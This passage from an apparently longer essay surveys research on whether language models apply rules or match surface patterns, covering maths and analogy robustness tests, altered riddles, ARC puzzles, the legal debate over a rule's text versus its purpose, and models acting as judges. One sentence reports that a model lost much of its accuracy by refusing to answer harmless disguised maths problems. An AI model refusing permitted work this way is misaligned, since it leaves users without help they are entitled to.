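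One such property is that some part of the input never makes a difference. To know that leads are a surface feature is to know this about them. A waiter who has seen the restaurant treat leather and nylon leads alike can swap one for the other by pattern matching, while one who knows that leads are irrelevant will also cope with a chain, a piece of string or no lead at all. A system can therefore ignore every surface change in its training data and still be matching patterns, so it is important to test it with new ones.

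This definition makes pattern matching much narrower than abstract pattern completion. When Llama3-70B continued "cloud fork …" with "cloud", it was not swapping parts without changing the answer, since replacing "cloud" with "lamp" changes the answer to "lamp". The definition strictly applies only to inputs of a fixed length, but if we extend it in the natural way, the model's success with arbitrary words was not pattern matching but something closer to applying one operation to any words.

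It can also be hard to tell whether a test is really new. A robot that has learned "turn right" may never have seen the instruction "turn left three times", but both instructions leave it facing the same way. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that researchers should count a sequence of operations as unseen only if its overall effect differs from that of every training sequence. Otherwise, a model that has learned the combined effect from another sequence can appear to combine operations in a new way.

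### Testing a system from the outside

Under some of these definitions, principled generalization and pattern matching differ in kind, and under others they do not. The definitions also differ in what an investigator would have to know to apply them.

| Definition | Kind of difference | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hahn and Chater | In kind: how a system matches a case to what it stores | Evidence of what it stores and compares |
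| Pothos | Of degree: how many properties count | Answers to varied cases and an agreed list of properties |
| Tenenbaum | Of degree: how concentrated belief is | Answers and a list of hypotheses |
| Chang and colleagues | In kind: whether swaps can reach the answer | Answers and the training data |

Hahn and Chater's definition is the hardest to apply to a system whose workings are unknown. They reviewed the usual behavioral tests and found that most could count against one explanation without establishing another. For example, people who learn to press a button longer for larger shapes will press even longer for a shape larger than any they have seen. None of the cases they remember involved such a long press, so this is strong evidence against similarity. But it isn't evidence for a stored rule, because a network with a single connection could do the same. Hahn and Chater thought that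 several kinds of evidence together could still be persuasive.

A system that reliably gets answers right outside the coverage of its training data must be doing something besides swapping parts, but right answers inside the coverage could come from either swapping parts or applying a rule. Applying this test requires the complete training data, which nobody outside the company has for most leading language models. The test is also hard to apply to people, because nobody has a complete record of what a person has seen.

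Experimenters can avoid this problem by teaching the system something new. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) describes a test of this kind with colored shapes, and the same test works in the restaurant. A trainee sees the staff refuse a diner with a dog on a lead, seat a diner with neither a dog nor a lead, and seat a diner with a lead but no dog. The next diner has a dog but no lead. A trainee who has inferred the simple rule that diners with dogs are refused will refuse this one. A trainee who compares the diner with earlier ones, giving equal weight to both features, will have equal reason to refuse or seat the diner, who has a dog, like the one the staff refused, and no lead, like one they seated. The diner with only a lead shows that leads are irrelevant, but has neither feature in common with the new diner and so does not help with the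 comparison.

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports a test like this on transformers. Models that had learned the examples in training followed the rule, while models given the examples in their input text went by overall similarity. This is roughly what one would expect if attention heads compare examples within a text and nothing compares a new case with the training data. But after extra training on sequences that required rules, the models also followed rules when the examples were in the text.

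By Hahn and Chater's standard, even the models that followed the rule may not have been applying one, since a network can behave this way without storing any rule. A system that compares remembered cases but pays attention only to dogs would also pass the test. The test measures a functional difference, namely which features change the answers, and it works for a person or a network without assuming anything about what goes on inside. It requires control over what the system learns, which nobody has over a finished language model. Researchers can instead take a problem that the model already solves, change a feature that the rule makes irrelevant, and see whether the model still gets the answer right.

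## Robustness to changes in surface features

Changing an irrelevant feature tests only half of what robustness requires. If a system applies a rule, its answers should be stable, meaning that they stay the same when only surface features change. They should also be responsive, meaning that they change when a relevant feature changes in a way that alters what the rule requires. Here are some invented answers from two waiters working under the sign "No dogs permitted":

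| Party at the door | What the sign requires | Waiter who refuses everyone | Waiter who goes by leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown dog on a lead | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Black dog on a lead | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Brown dog off its lead | Refuse | Refuse | Seat |
| Lead but no dog | Seat | Refuse | Refuse |

The waiter who refuses everyone is perfectly stable, so he would get full marks on a test that varied only colors and leads. Only the last party shows that he isn't applying the rule, because he still refuses when there is no dog. The waiter who goes by leads ignores color, but he is neither stable nor responsive, because he changes his answer when the lead comes off and keeps it when the dog stays at home.

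### Deciding what counts as surface

Whether a feature is superficial depends on the rule and its purpose. A dog's color doesn't matter to the restaurant, but its training might. Training isn't mentioned on the sign, so a waiter who goes by the text should treat a trained dog like any other. But the owner wanted a quiet restaurant, and a dog that has learned not to bark would disturb nobody. If a model refuses untrained dogs and seats trained ones, a tester will call its answers unstable when judging by the text, but responsive to a relevant difference when judging by the purpose.

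The test presupposes an understanding of the rule, but it is the tester's understanding, not the system's. In the same way, a teacher who can add can easily find out whether a pupil can. The results are harder to interpret when competent people disagree about which features matter, because a low score may then show only that the system's answers differ from the test writer's.

Testers can avoid some of this by waiting to decide which features are relevant. They can vary the color, the lead, the training and the noise one at a time, and record which changes alter the model's answers. People who disagree about the rule can then each compare the record with their own view. Someone still has to choose which features to vary, and may not think of the one that matters to the model, just as an onlooker who never thought of leads would have missed what was odd about the new waiter.

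Testers can also stick to problems whose answers people agree on. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) uses school arithmetic because each problem has a single undisputed answer, so a drop in accuracy can't come from disagreement about what is right. Much of the research on robustness uses mathematics or puzzles, but even there researchers have disagreed about whether a change was superficial.

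### The dispute over analogies

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, the solver sees that "a b c d" becomes "a b c e" and must say what "i j k l" becomes. Most people answer "i j k m".

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave people and three GPT models the same kinds of analogy problem in the normal alphabet and in made-up ones, which had up to 20 letters out of place or used symbols instead of letters. On the simplest problems, people did about as well with the made-up alphabets as with the normal one, while the models' accuracy fell, most of all with symbols. Across all the alphabets, people got 75% of these problems right and GPT-4 got 45%. On the hardest problems,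 both did badly with every alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell also used grids of digits with one cell missing, which the solver fills in by finding the pattern in the rows and columns. In the original puzzles the gap was always at the bottom right. When they moved it to a random cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on GPT-4 or people. In a third test, solvers read a story and chose which of two others was the better analogy to it. GPT-4 got all 18 problems right when the correct story came first and 13 when it came second. The order made no difference to people. Lewis told the University of Amsterdam that the models' reasoning seems to be "less about true abstract understanding and more about pattern matching".

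Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, had already replied to an earlier version of the alphabet experiment. They argued that a shuffled alphabet is more than a surface change, because the solver has to convert letters into positions, which takes counting, and language models are bad at counting. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. Without being told to, it wrote code to find the positions of the letters, and it then did about as well as people. Ordinary GPT-4 did much worse. (Webb later helped to trace the circuit that completes ABA patterns in Llama3-70B.)

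Lewis and Mitchell answered that solving these problems doesn't require knowing that b is the sixth letter. The solver only has to understand what it means for one letter to come after another, and apply that to the new alphabet. They had checked that the models could do this, and GPT-4 almost always named the right letter when asked which one came before or after another.

That check is evidence against the simplest version of the counting explanation, though finding one neighbor is easier than finding several and keeping track of them. The experiment with code is also hard to interpret because Webb and colleagues changed two things at once. They told GPT-4 without code to give only its answer, whereas the version with code usually wrote out lengthy reasoning first, which may explain some of its improvement. Even so, the success of the version with code suggests that GPT-4 could identify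 the analogies but had trouble with the intermediate steps.

The digit grids are better evidence of fragility. Moving the gap requires no extra counting, and GPT-4 found the gap every time Lewis and Mitchell asked where it was. One possible explanation is that a gap at the end lets a model solve the puzzle by continuing the text, as it was trained to do. If so, GPT-4 was relying on a feature unrelated to the pattern in the grid. But these models are now several generations old, and they had to answer without written working.

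### Altered mathematics problems

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems, and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Changing the numbers usually changes the answer, so this tests whether a model can use the same method again. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions, though sometimes only slightly. Gemma2-9b, a small Google model, fell from 87% to 79%, while GPT-4o stayed at 95%. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

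Adding an irrelevant remark had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. With remarks like this, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63%, and that of o1-preview, the best model in the study, fell to 77%. People usually mention things for a reason, which might excuse the kiwi mistake. It is harder to excuse o1-preview for taking 10% off today's prices because a problem said that prices were 10% lower last year. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models can't genuinely reason and instead imitate the steps they saw in training.

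The evidence from names and numbers has held up less well than the evidence from irrelevant remarks. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also tend to contain larger numbers, and once the researchers allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. The size of the numbers doesn't affect the method, so in one sense it is a surface feature. But larger numbers make the arithmetic harder for people too, and someone who makes a mistake in a multiplication may still have known what to multiply.

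These results don't show that the other 12 models were robust. A model that would get 90% of such problems right in the long run could easily score from 84% to 96% on a set of 100, so a real drop of a few points is hard to detect. Długosz and colleagues also left out the irrelevant remarks, which caused the largest drops.

Golsefid tested four newer models on the same 100 problems and on versions with changes such as paraphrases, spelling mistakes, odd formatting and irrelevant sentences. OpenAI's o4-mini got 98% of the original problems right. With irrelevant sentences added, it scored 97% on a measure that gives more weight to the most heavily altered problems. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, fell from 89% to 68%. This shows that a model can withstand many surface changes that mislead another model from the same company. It doesn't prove that o4-mini would have avoided the mistake prompted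 by the remark about small kiwis, which may have been more tempting than the sentences added here.

For the stronger models of early 2026, the best evidence comes from much harder problems. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the order of the words, interleaved two problems word by word, or wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid. They told the models how to undo nearly all of the disguises. On average, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Some smaller open models lost about half their accuracy.

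Even Gemini's score depended on the disguise. On the 2024 problems, it scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when the text ran up and down the columns. Models process text in chunks of several letters, so a disguise that breaks up the chunks changes the input more for them than for a person. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer, and Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the disguised problems as attacks. The refusals are a failure of stability, since the disguise changed the response, but they are hardly evidence about Claude's mathematical ability.

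A model may also get a stable score on disguised problems by undoing the disguise and remembering the answer to the original problem. To rule this out, testers have to change something that affects the answer.

### When a relevant feature changes

*The Riddle Riddle* used 30 well-known riddles and an altered version of each. In one of the originals, a cowboy arrives in a town on Friday, stays three days, and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick, and the answer is that Monday is three days after Friday. The researchers gave both versions of each riddle to nine models, and gave 100 people three riddles of each kind.

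| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 85% right | 51% right |
| People | 51% right | 81% right |

The models often answered the altered riddles as if they still contained a trick. Memorization seems to be part of the reason. Given the first 40% of a riddle, some models could complete many of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to get the original right and the altered version wrong. People had a different difficulty with the originals, since someone who can't think of the horse may still have understood every word of the question.

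The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. *The Riddle Riddle* tested them without extended reasoning and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, while people had paper and no time limit. Ending a question with "How is that possible?" also encourages the reader to expect a trick, but people saw the same question and were much less likely to invent one. Some models did better than others, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took most of the altered riddles at face value.

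Models sometimes reach the correct answer to an altered problem and then reject it. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes problems that researchers reworked to ask for a different quantity. In one, the original answer was 20 and the new answer was −1. The model calculated −1, rejected it on the grounds that a number of feet can't be negative, and produced a spurious calculation that gave 20. Such mistakes were more common on older collections of problems, which models are more likely to have seen in training. This again suggests that memory was interfering.

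Golsefid tested responsiveness by making problems impossible to answer, so that a model should object instead of giving a number. When essential information was missing, the four models objected at least 92% of the time. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, such as someone eating twelve of nine apples, three of them objected only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise tended to do the arithmetic. The instructions asked for a final number, which may have discouraged objections, but the models still objected to missing information under the same instructions. The three included o4-mini, which had been almost unaffected by surface changes, so a model can be very stable under such changes and still overlook a change that matters.

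### Right answers from unintended rules

These tests score only answers, but Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, also scored the rules behind them. They used 480 puzzles like those in ARC, a test François Chollet introduced in 2019, but simpler. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. They asked three models to state the rule as well as produce the grid, and compared the results with data from an earlier study of people. OpenAI's o3 got 76% of the grids right and people got 73%. But about 27% of o3's right answers came with a rule that was wrong or that the designers had not intended, compared with about 7% of people's.

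In one puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the color in the middle of a row. The models received the colors as code numbers, and Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that occurred least often, sort them, and take the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but it could fail with different codes. For example, if a row of red, blue and green had the codes 2, 5 and 9, both rules would pick blue. If we swapped the codes for red and blue, the middle color would still be blue, but the second smallest number would stand for red.

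The designers thought of the codes as arbitrary labels, which makes their order a surface feature. But a model that receives numbers has some reason to think their order matters, and Claude's rule fitted every example it had seen. It is therefore fairer to call the rule unintended than wrong. Most people who see a picture expect a puzzle like this to be about objects and positions, and the model lacked that expectation. The researchers' preliminary experiments suggest that models also depend on the usual code numbers in the first two official versions of ARC.

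The 27% and 7% figures are imprecise. Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. A model's stated rule may also not be what produced its grid, although the two agreed in over 90% of the cases they checked. When they ran the models three times on the same puzzles, the rule fell into the same category every time for only about 55% of puzzles. Still, the gap is large enough to show that two solvers with similar scores can differ in how they would handle further changes in surface features.

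The researchers found the opposite problem when they gave the models pictures instead of numbers. The model o3 got only 29% of the grids right, yet it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. It often seemed to know what to do but failed to do it, so judging it by its answers alone would have underestimated it.

The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, places the solver in interactive environments and leaves it to work out how they behave. In *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve every environment and that leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to the ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reports in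 *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

The gap of about 30 points between Astra's two scores could have several explanations. If the environments work the same way in both setups, the setup is a surface feature, and Astra is surprisingly sensitive to it. But a setup can also affect what a solver can do. If the adapted setup mainly helps the model keep track of what it has already tried, the gap is like the difference between doing long multiplication on paper and in one's head. If it contains hints about this kind of environment, the score of 100% is weaker evidence of how well Astra would do in an unfamiliar one. In any of these cases, critics can no longer point to ARC-AGI-3 as something that people can do and models can't. But we can't tell from the scores which rules the models inferred. Finding out would require a study like Beger's.

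### Which people to compare with

Claims that models are fragile often assume that people are not. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that a schoolchild who understood mathematics wouldn't vary as much as the models did when only the names changed, but they tested no schoolchildren. Golikov and colleagues call their disguises trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they didn't test this either. Both claims may be right, but it is risky to guess which changes people will ignore, because odd spacing misled 43 of 44 students who knew the order of operations.

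When researchers test people, the results depend on whom they test and how they present the problems. Lewis and Mitchell's online participants did better on the original letter problems than the university students in the 2023 study, at least on the simplest ones. In the study of colored grids, people saw pictures, while the models got their best scores when given numbers. People given rows of numbers might also have started sorting them.

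A fair baseline depends on the claim. To show that people generalize in a principled way and models don't, researchers should make the same changes to the problems for both, give both the same chance to reason, and compare how much each one's performance drops from its original level. Lewis and Mitchell came close to this, except that the models had to answer at once while people could spend a minute or two on each problem. For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, the useful comparison is with whoever would otherwise do the job, not with the average participant in an online study.

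### Threshold or degree

It makes more sense to treat robustness as a matter of degree, and to measure it separately for each kind of change, than to require that a system never fail. A rule covers every case of some kind, but if a single failure under a surface change showed that a system wasn't following the rule, then the students misled by spacing wouldn't be following the order of operations, and hardly anyone would be following any rule.

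Golsefid makes each kind of change in up to five levels of severity. A model "collapses" at the first level where its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. With irrelevant sentences added, GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the first level and o4-mini never did. With contradictory instructions, all four models collapsed at some level. The 80% threshold is a choice, and a hospital would presumably want a higher one than a homework app would. The threshold is also relative to each model's accuracy on the original problems, which can make a weak model look better than it is. Phi4-mini, the weakest of the four, got 72% of the original problems right and 73% with irrelevant sentences added, so it counts as robust to them.

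A percentage also doesn't show the pattern of the mistakes. Two waiters might each wrongly seat 2 dogs out of 100. One gets distracted now and then. The other identifies dogs by their leads, and only two of the 100 came without one. If the neighborhood's dog owners stop using leads, the first waiter will still make about two mistakes in a hundred, but the second will seat nearly every dog.

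## Sensitivity to what a rule is for

A waiter enforcing the rule "No dogs permitted" could recognize every dog, regardless of its lead, color or any other surface feature, and still turn away a blind diner with a guide dog. The waiter would be following the rule's text but not its purpose. In most robustness tests, a rule's text and purpose call for the same answer, so the tests can't show whether a system responds to the purpose at all. To find out, researchers need cases in which the two call for different answers.

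### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1950s, usually using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart (1958) discussed this rule in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. It clearly applies to cars, but it is less clear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that the words of a rule have a core of clear cases, which judges can decide from the language alone, and a "penumbra" of doubtful cases, where judges have to consider something else, such as what the rule is for.

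Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that judges have to consider a rule's purpose even in core cases. Suppose some local patriots want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it hardly seems to be what the rule was meant to keep out. Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man has fallen asleep sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. Another has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the first man has broken the law as written, but its purpose was presumably to stop people using the station as a bedroom, which only the second man is trying to do.

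Fuller concluded that the language of a rule never settles a case by itself. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thought the truck example supports a weaker conclusion. The example is troubling only because the word "vehicle" so clearly covers the truck. If the rule's words had no meaning apart from its purpose, the two could not conflict.

Schauer's earlier book *Playing by the Rules* (1991), which also uses a restaurant's ban on dogs, explains how such conflicts arise. The owner wants to prevent disturbance, but that is hard to define and easy to argue about at the door, so he bans dogs, which are easier to recognize and often cause it. As a result, the rule covers too much, since it excludes the quiet guide dog, and too little, since it lets in the squawking parrot. For the owner's purpose, being a dog is a bit like being on a leather lead, a convenient indication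 of what matters. But the new waiter came to rely on leads by accident, whereas the owner chose dogs deliberately and told the staff to go by them.

Someone can also follow a rule's purpose so closely that they aren't following the rule. Imagine a waiter who asks whether each party will be noisy, refuses those that will, and seats everyone else. This waiter would act the same way if the sign were taken down. On Schauer's account, people follow a rule only if they give its text some weight even when the text serves the purpose badly. Schauer allowed that a bad enough result could still justify setting the text aside.

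### Crossing text with purpose

To separate the two influences, experimenters write four cases for each rule, one for every combination of text violated or not and purpose violated or not. The noisy dog, guide dog, parrot and diner with no animal are one such set. Another rule bans shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. Someone in dirty boots violates both text and purpose, while someone with clean bare feet violates neither. Brand-new shoes violate only the text, and very dirty bare feet violate only the purpose. Participants say how strongly they agree that the person broke the rule. Here are some invented ratings, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

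| | Goes by the text | Goes by the purpose | Weighs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy dog | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Quiet guide dog | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Squawking parrot | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| No animal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of text | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Effect of purpose | 0 | 6 | 2 |

The effect of text is the average rating of the two cases that violate the text, minus the average rating of the two that don't. For the person who weighs both, this is 6 − 2 = 4, and the effect of purpose, calculated the same way, is 5 − 3 = 2.

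As in the number game, averages can hide disagreement. If two thirds of a group went by the text and one third went by the purpose, the group's average ratings would exactly match the last column. Wide disagreement about the guide dog and the parrot would be a sign of such a split.

### What people do in a hurry

Brian Flanagan, a legal scholar at Maynooth University, and colleagues used this design in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (2023) to study the effect of time. Some people had to answer within 4 seconds, while others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Nunes and colleagues, who include Flanagan, report that people who had to answer quickly were 48 percentage points more likely to say that someone had broken the rule when the person had violated its text, and 39 points more likely when the person had violated its purpose. Among those who had to wait, the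 effect of text was 66 points and the effect of purpose was 24.

Flanagan and colleagues suggest that people have an immediate moral reaction to a case and can suppress it if they get a few seconds to think. That would explain why people who waited before answering relied more on the rule's words and less on its purpose. But the people who waited also had to justify their answers in a short paragraph. It is easier to defend an answer by pointing to a rule's words than by guessing at its purpose, so having to give reasons may have caused part of the effect.

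### Thirteen models and 115 people

Nunes and colleagues gave cases of this kind to language models in five experiments, the first of which also included 115 people. Three of the rules in that experiment banned dogs from a restaurant, vehicles from a park and shoes from a home, and the fourth banned shooting wild animals. Half the participants read descriptions from the 2023 study, which had been online for some time. The others read new descriptions with the same structure, in which a squawking parrot replaced a naughty monkey and a service dog replaced the guide dog. The researchers had collected all the answers by January 2025, before putting the new descriptions online. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90b, and none had training data from after May 2024.

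Text and purpose both affected every model's answers, with the new descriptions as well as the old ones. The models' answers varied less from run to run than people's did from person to person. If the models had mixed literal and purposive runs in the two-to-one proportion above, their standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread, would have averaged about 1.4 points across the four kinds of case. The actual figures were between 0.57 and 0.70, so the models' intermediate averages can't come mainly from such a mixture. A model could still have gone by the text for some rules and by the purpose for others. People's figure was 1.16, which is more compatible with a division between literal and purposive people.

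Nunes and colleagues predicted, before collecting the data, that people and models would treat the old and new descriptions alike. But the effect of text on people's ratings fell from 3.1 points with the old descriptions to 2.8 with the new ones. It fell by more for all four models, while the effect of purpose rose. Nunes and colleagues think that people and models noticed a subtle difference that the researchers had missed, and they count this as evidence of competence.

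The models can't have copied the shift from published answers, because nobody had published any for the new descriptions. But people's shift was small enough that chance alone would produce one at least as large about 4% of the time. The four models learned from similar text and might all react to a word like "squawking" in the same way, so their results are not independent confirmations.

The new descriptions also had new wording but the same rules. A system that had learned to treat monkeys and parrots as interchangeable noisy pets could have handled the new cases by swapping parts of the old ones, which is what Chang and colleagues mean by pattern matching. The experiment is good evidence against rote memorization, but it does not show that the models could do the same with an unfamiliar rule, because the vehicles rule is one of the best-known examples in legal philosophy and many restaurants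 that ban dogs make an exception for guide dogs.

The second experiment gave the same cases to four newer and mostly cheaper models: Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3. It used four versions of the opening instructions and sometimes reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "strongly agree". A model that answered 6 or 7 whenever a case mentioned a dog would have been badly wrong on the reversed scale. The changes affected the ratings somewhat, but text and purpose influenced them in the expected direction under every instruction and on both scales. The median correlation between models' and people's average ratings was 0.91, and the lowest was 0.78.

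A correlation of 0.91 is limited evidence of sensitivity to purpose, because in the table of invented ratings, the person who goes by the text and ignores the purpose has a correlation of 0.89 with the person who weighs both. They agree about the noisy dog and the diner with no animal, and both rate the guide dog as a worse violation than the parrot. Violating the purpose raised models' ratings when the text was held fixed, which is better evidence that models are sensitive to purpose.

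### When a competent model should differ from people

Nunes and colleagues next told models either that they had 4 seconds to answer or that they had to reflect for 15 seconds. These instructions could not change how long a model thought, because it could answer only with a single number, which took the same amount of computation either way. Nunes and colleagues argue that a competent model should ignore the instructions. People answer differently in a hurry because they have less time to think, but telling a model to hurry did not reduce its computation. A model that had memorized the published results might still imitate hurried and unhurried people.

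This is why they say agreement with people is neither necessary nor sufficient for competence. If something affects people only by limiting their ability to think, a system without that limit may have to answer differently from people to be competent.

The time instructions had no effect on the answers of GPT-4o and Llama. When only the rule's text was violated, Gemini and Claude 3 Opus were less likely to say that someone had broken the rule if they had been told to hurry (54% instead of 70% for Gemini, and 89% instead of 98% for Claude). People showed the same tendency. When only the rule's purpose was violated, Gemini's answers hardly changed, and Claude found fewer violations in a hurry (18% instead of 24%), whereas people in a hurry find more.

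When Nunes and colleagues repeated the experiment with the four newer models, the time instructions affected all of them. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash changed in the same direction as people, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3, unlike people, gave purpose more weight after being told to reflect. Most of these effects appeared under only some versions of the instructions, but text and purpose mattered throughout.

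It is not obvious that a competent model should ignore the deadline. The short opening instructions told models that they were participants in a study, or assistants acting as participants, so a model might reasonably have tried to answer as a hurried person would. The interpretation also risks counting any result in the models' favor. Nunes and colleagues treat it as evidence of mastery both when models agree with people about the dogs and when they differ from people by ignoring the deadline. This can be consistent if they decide in advance which features are relevant. But a model that reacts to the deadline in the opposite way from people has been influenced by something irrelevant, which shows neither competence nor memorization of the human results.

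In the last experiment, Nunes and colleagues ran GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They found no clear change in most models' answers. With Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of text fell from 79 percentage points at low effort to 69 at high, whereas it rose for people when they had more time. GPT-OSS found more violations at low effort than at medium or high.

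Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models usually apply rules fluently, without needing to reason at length. But a high effort setting doesn't guarantee more reasoning. In a small follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote out its reasoning for only 3 of 24 answers at high effort. Some models may therefore have given the same answers at every setting because the amount of reasoning barely changed.

### Models as judges

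Other researchers have found that models are more rigid than people. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had behaved similarly in the same experiment.

Federal judges had done the opposite. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn report that precedent had no detectable effect on judges' decisions, but the share who upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but did not mention what the defendants were like. Only 31 judges took part, divided among four versions of the case, so the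 size of the gap is uncertain.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o less formalist by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude wrote and Posner and Saran edited.

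In a follow-up with GPT-5, Posner and Saran used a dispute over which state's law applies to a car accident. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had already given this case to 61 federal judges. Some judges imagined they were in Wyoming, where a clear rule applies the law of the place of the accident. Others imagined they were in South Dakota, where a looser standard applies the law of the state most closely connected to the dispute. The judges followed the law about 77% of the time under the rule and less than half the time under the standard. Klerman and Spamann found no effect of sympathy. GPT-5 followed the law every time under both the rule and the standard.

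Posner doubts that this makes GPT-5 a better judge. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner's explanation is that models learn the "official story" of the law from written opinions, which leave out some of what influences judges. For example, a model trained on the written reasons of Spamann and Klöhn's judges would not learn that the defendant's character mattered.

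However, judges leave sympathy out of their reasons because it isn't supposed to matter. If so, GPT-4o followed the judges' professed principles better than they did. South Dakota's looser standard is a better example for Posner because it leaves judges some discretion. Some of the departures that Posner and Saran count as errors could be reasonable uses of that discretion. Even so, a judge who uses discretion well might give the same answer as GPT-5, and the experiment can't show whether a good reason to answer differently would have changed GPT-5's answer.

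### Unclear words

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models had trouble with the text itself. The study was a response to Kevin Newsom, a federal judge who had asked AI models about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about whether a contractor's insurance for landscaping work covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. The researchers took 138 similar insurance scenarios and asked 15 models about each one in nine ways. For example, they changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", asked whether the person was *not* covered, or reversed the order of two options.

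Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced consistent answers to all nine questions. Three of the smaller models gave the same answer to the basic question for every scenario, so they were ignoring the scenario. GPT-4, the most capable model in the study, answered all nine questions consistently for only 5 scenarios, though for another 63 only one answer was inconsistent with the rest. Its answers to the basic question agreed moderately well with those of people in an earlier survey. With the best possible cutoff for turning its probabilities into yes or no, it would have matched the majority of people in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

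In one scenario, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, and the paint leaks through the floor. The insurance covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favored saying that the artist was covered, but only 17% of people said so. GPT-4's answer could reflect the purpose of the insurance, which is to cover leaks, since paint ruins a ceiling just as water does. But GPT-4 was asked to consider how people would understand the words "internal source", and a bathtub is inside the house, so it may have answered a narrower question than people did.

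Purushothama and colleagues chose models that, except for GPT-4, had little training beyond next-word prediction and basic instruction-following. They wanted to test Newsom's suggestion that training on a vast amount of text is enough to make a model a good guide to ordinary meaning. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about current models. They mention a later study by Petersen and colleagues in which GPT-5's answers were fairly stable when it could reason, although they still didn't match people's answers well. Nobody gave people all nine versions of the question, and some are hard for anyone, such as one that asks whether you disagree with the statement that the person is not covered.

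### Whether the findings conflict

These studies seem to disagree about whether models are sensitive to a rule's purpose, rigid, or erratic, mostly because they varied different things.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Nunes and colleagues | Whether a case violated a rule's text or its stated purpose | Gave weight to both |
| Posner and Saran | How sympathetic the defendant seemed, and what precedent required | Ignored sympathy and followed precedent |
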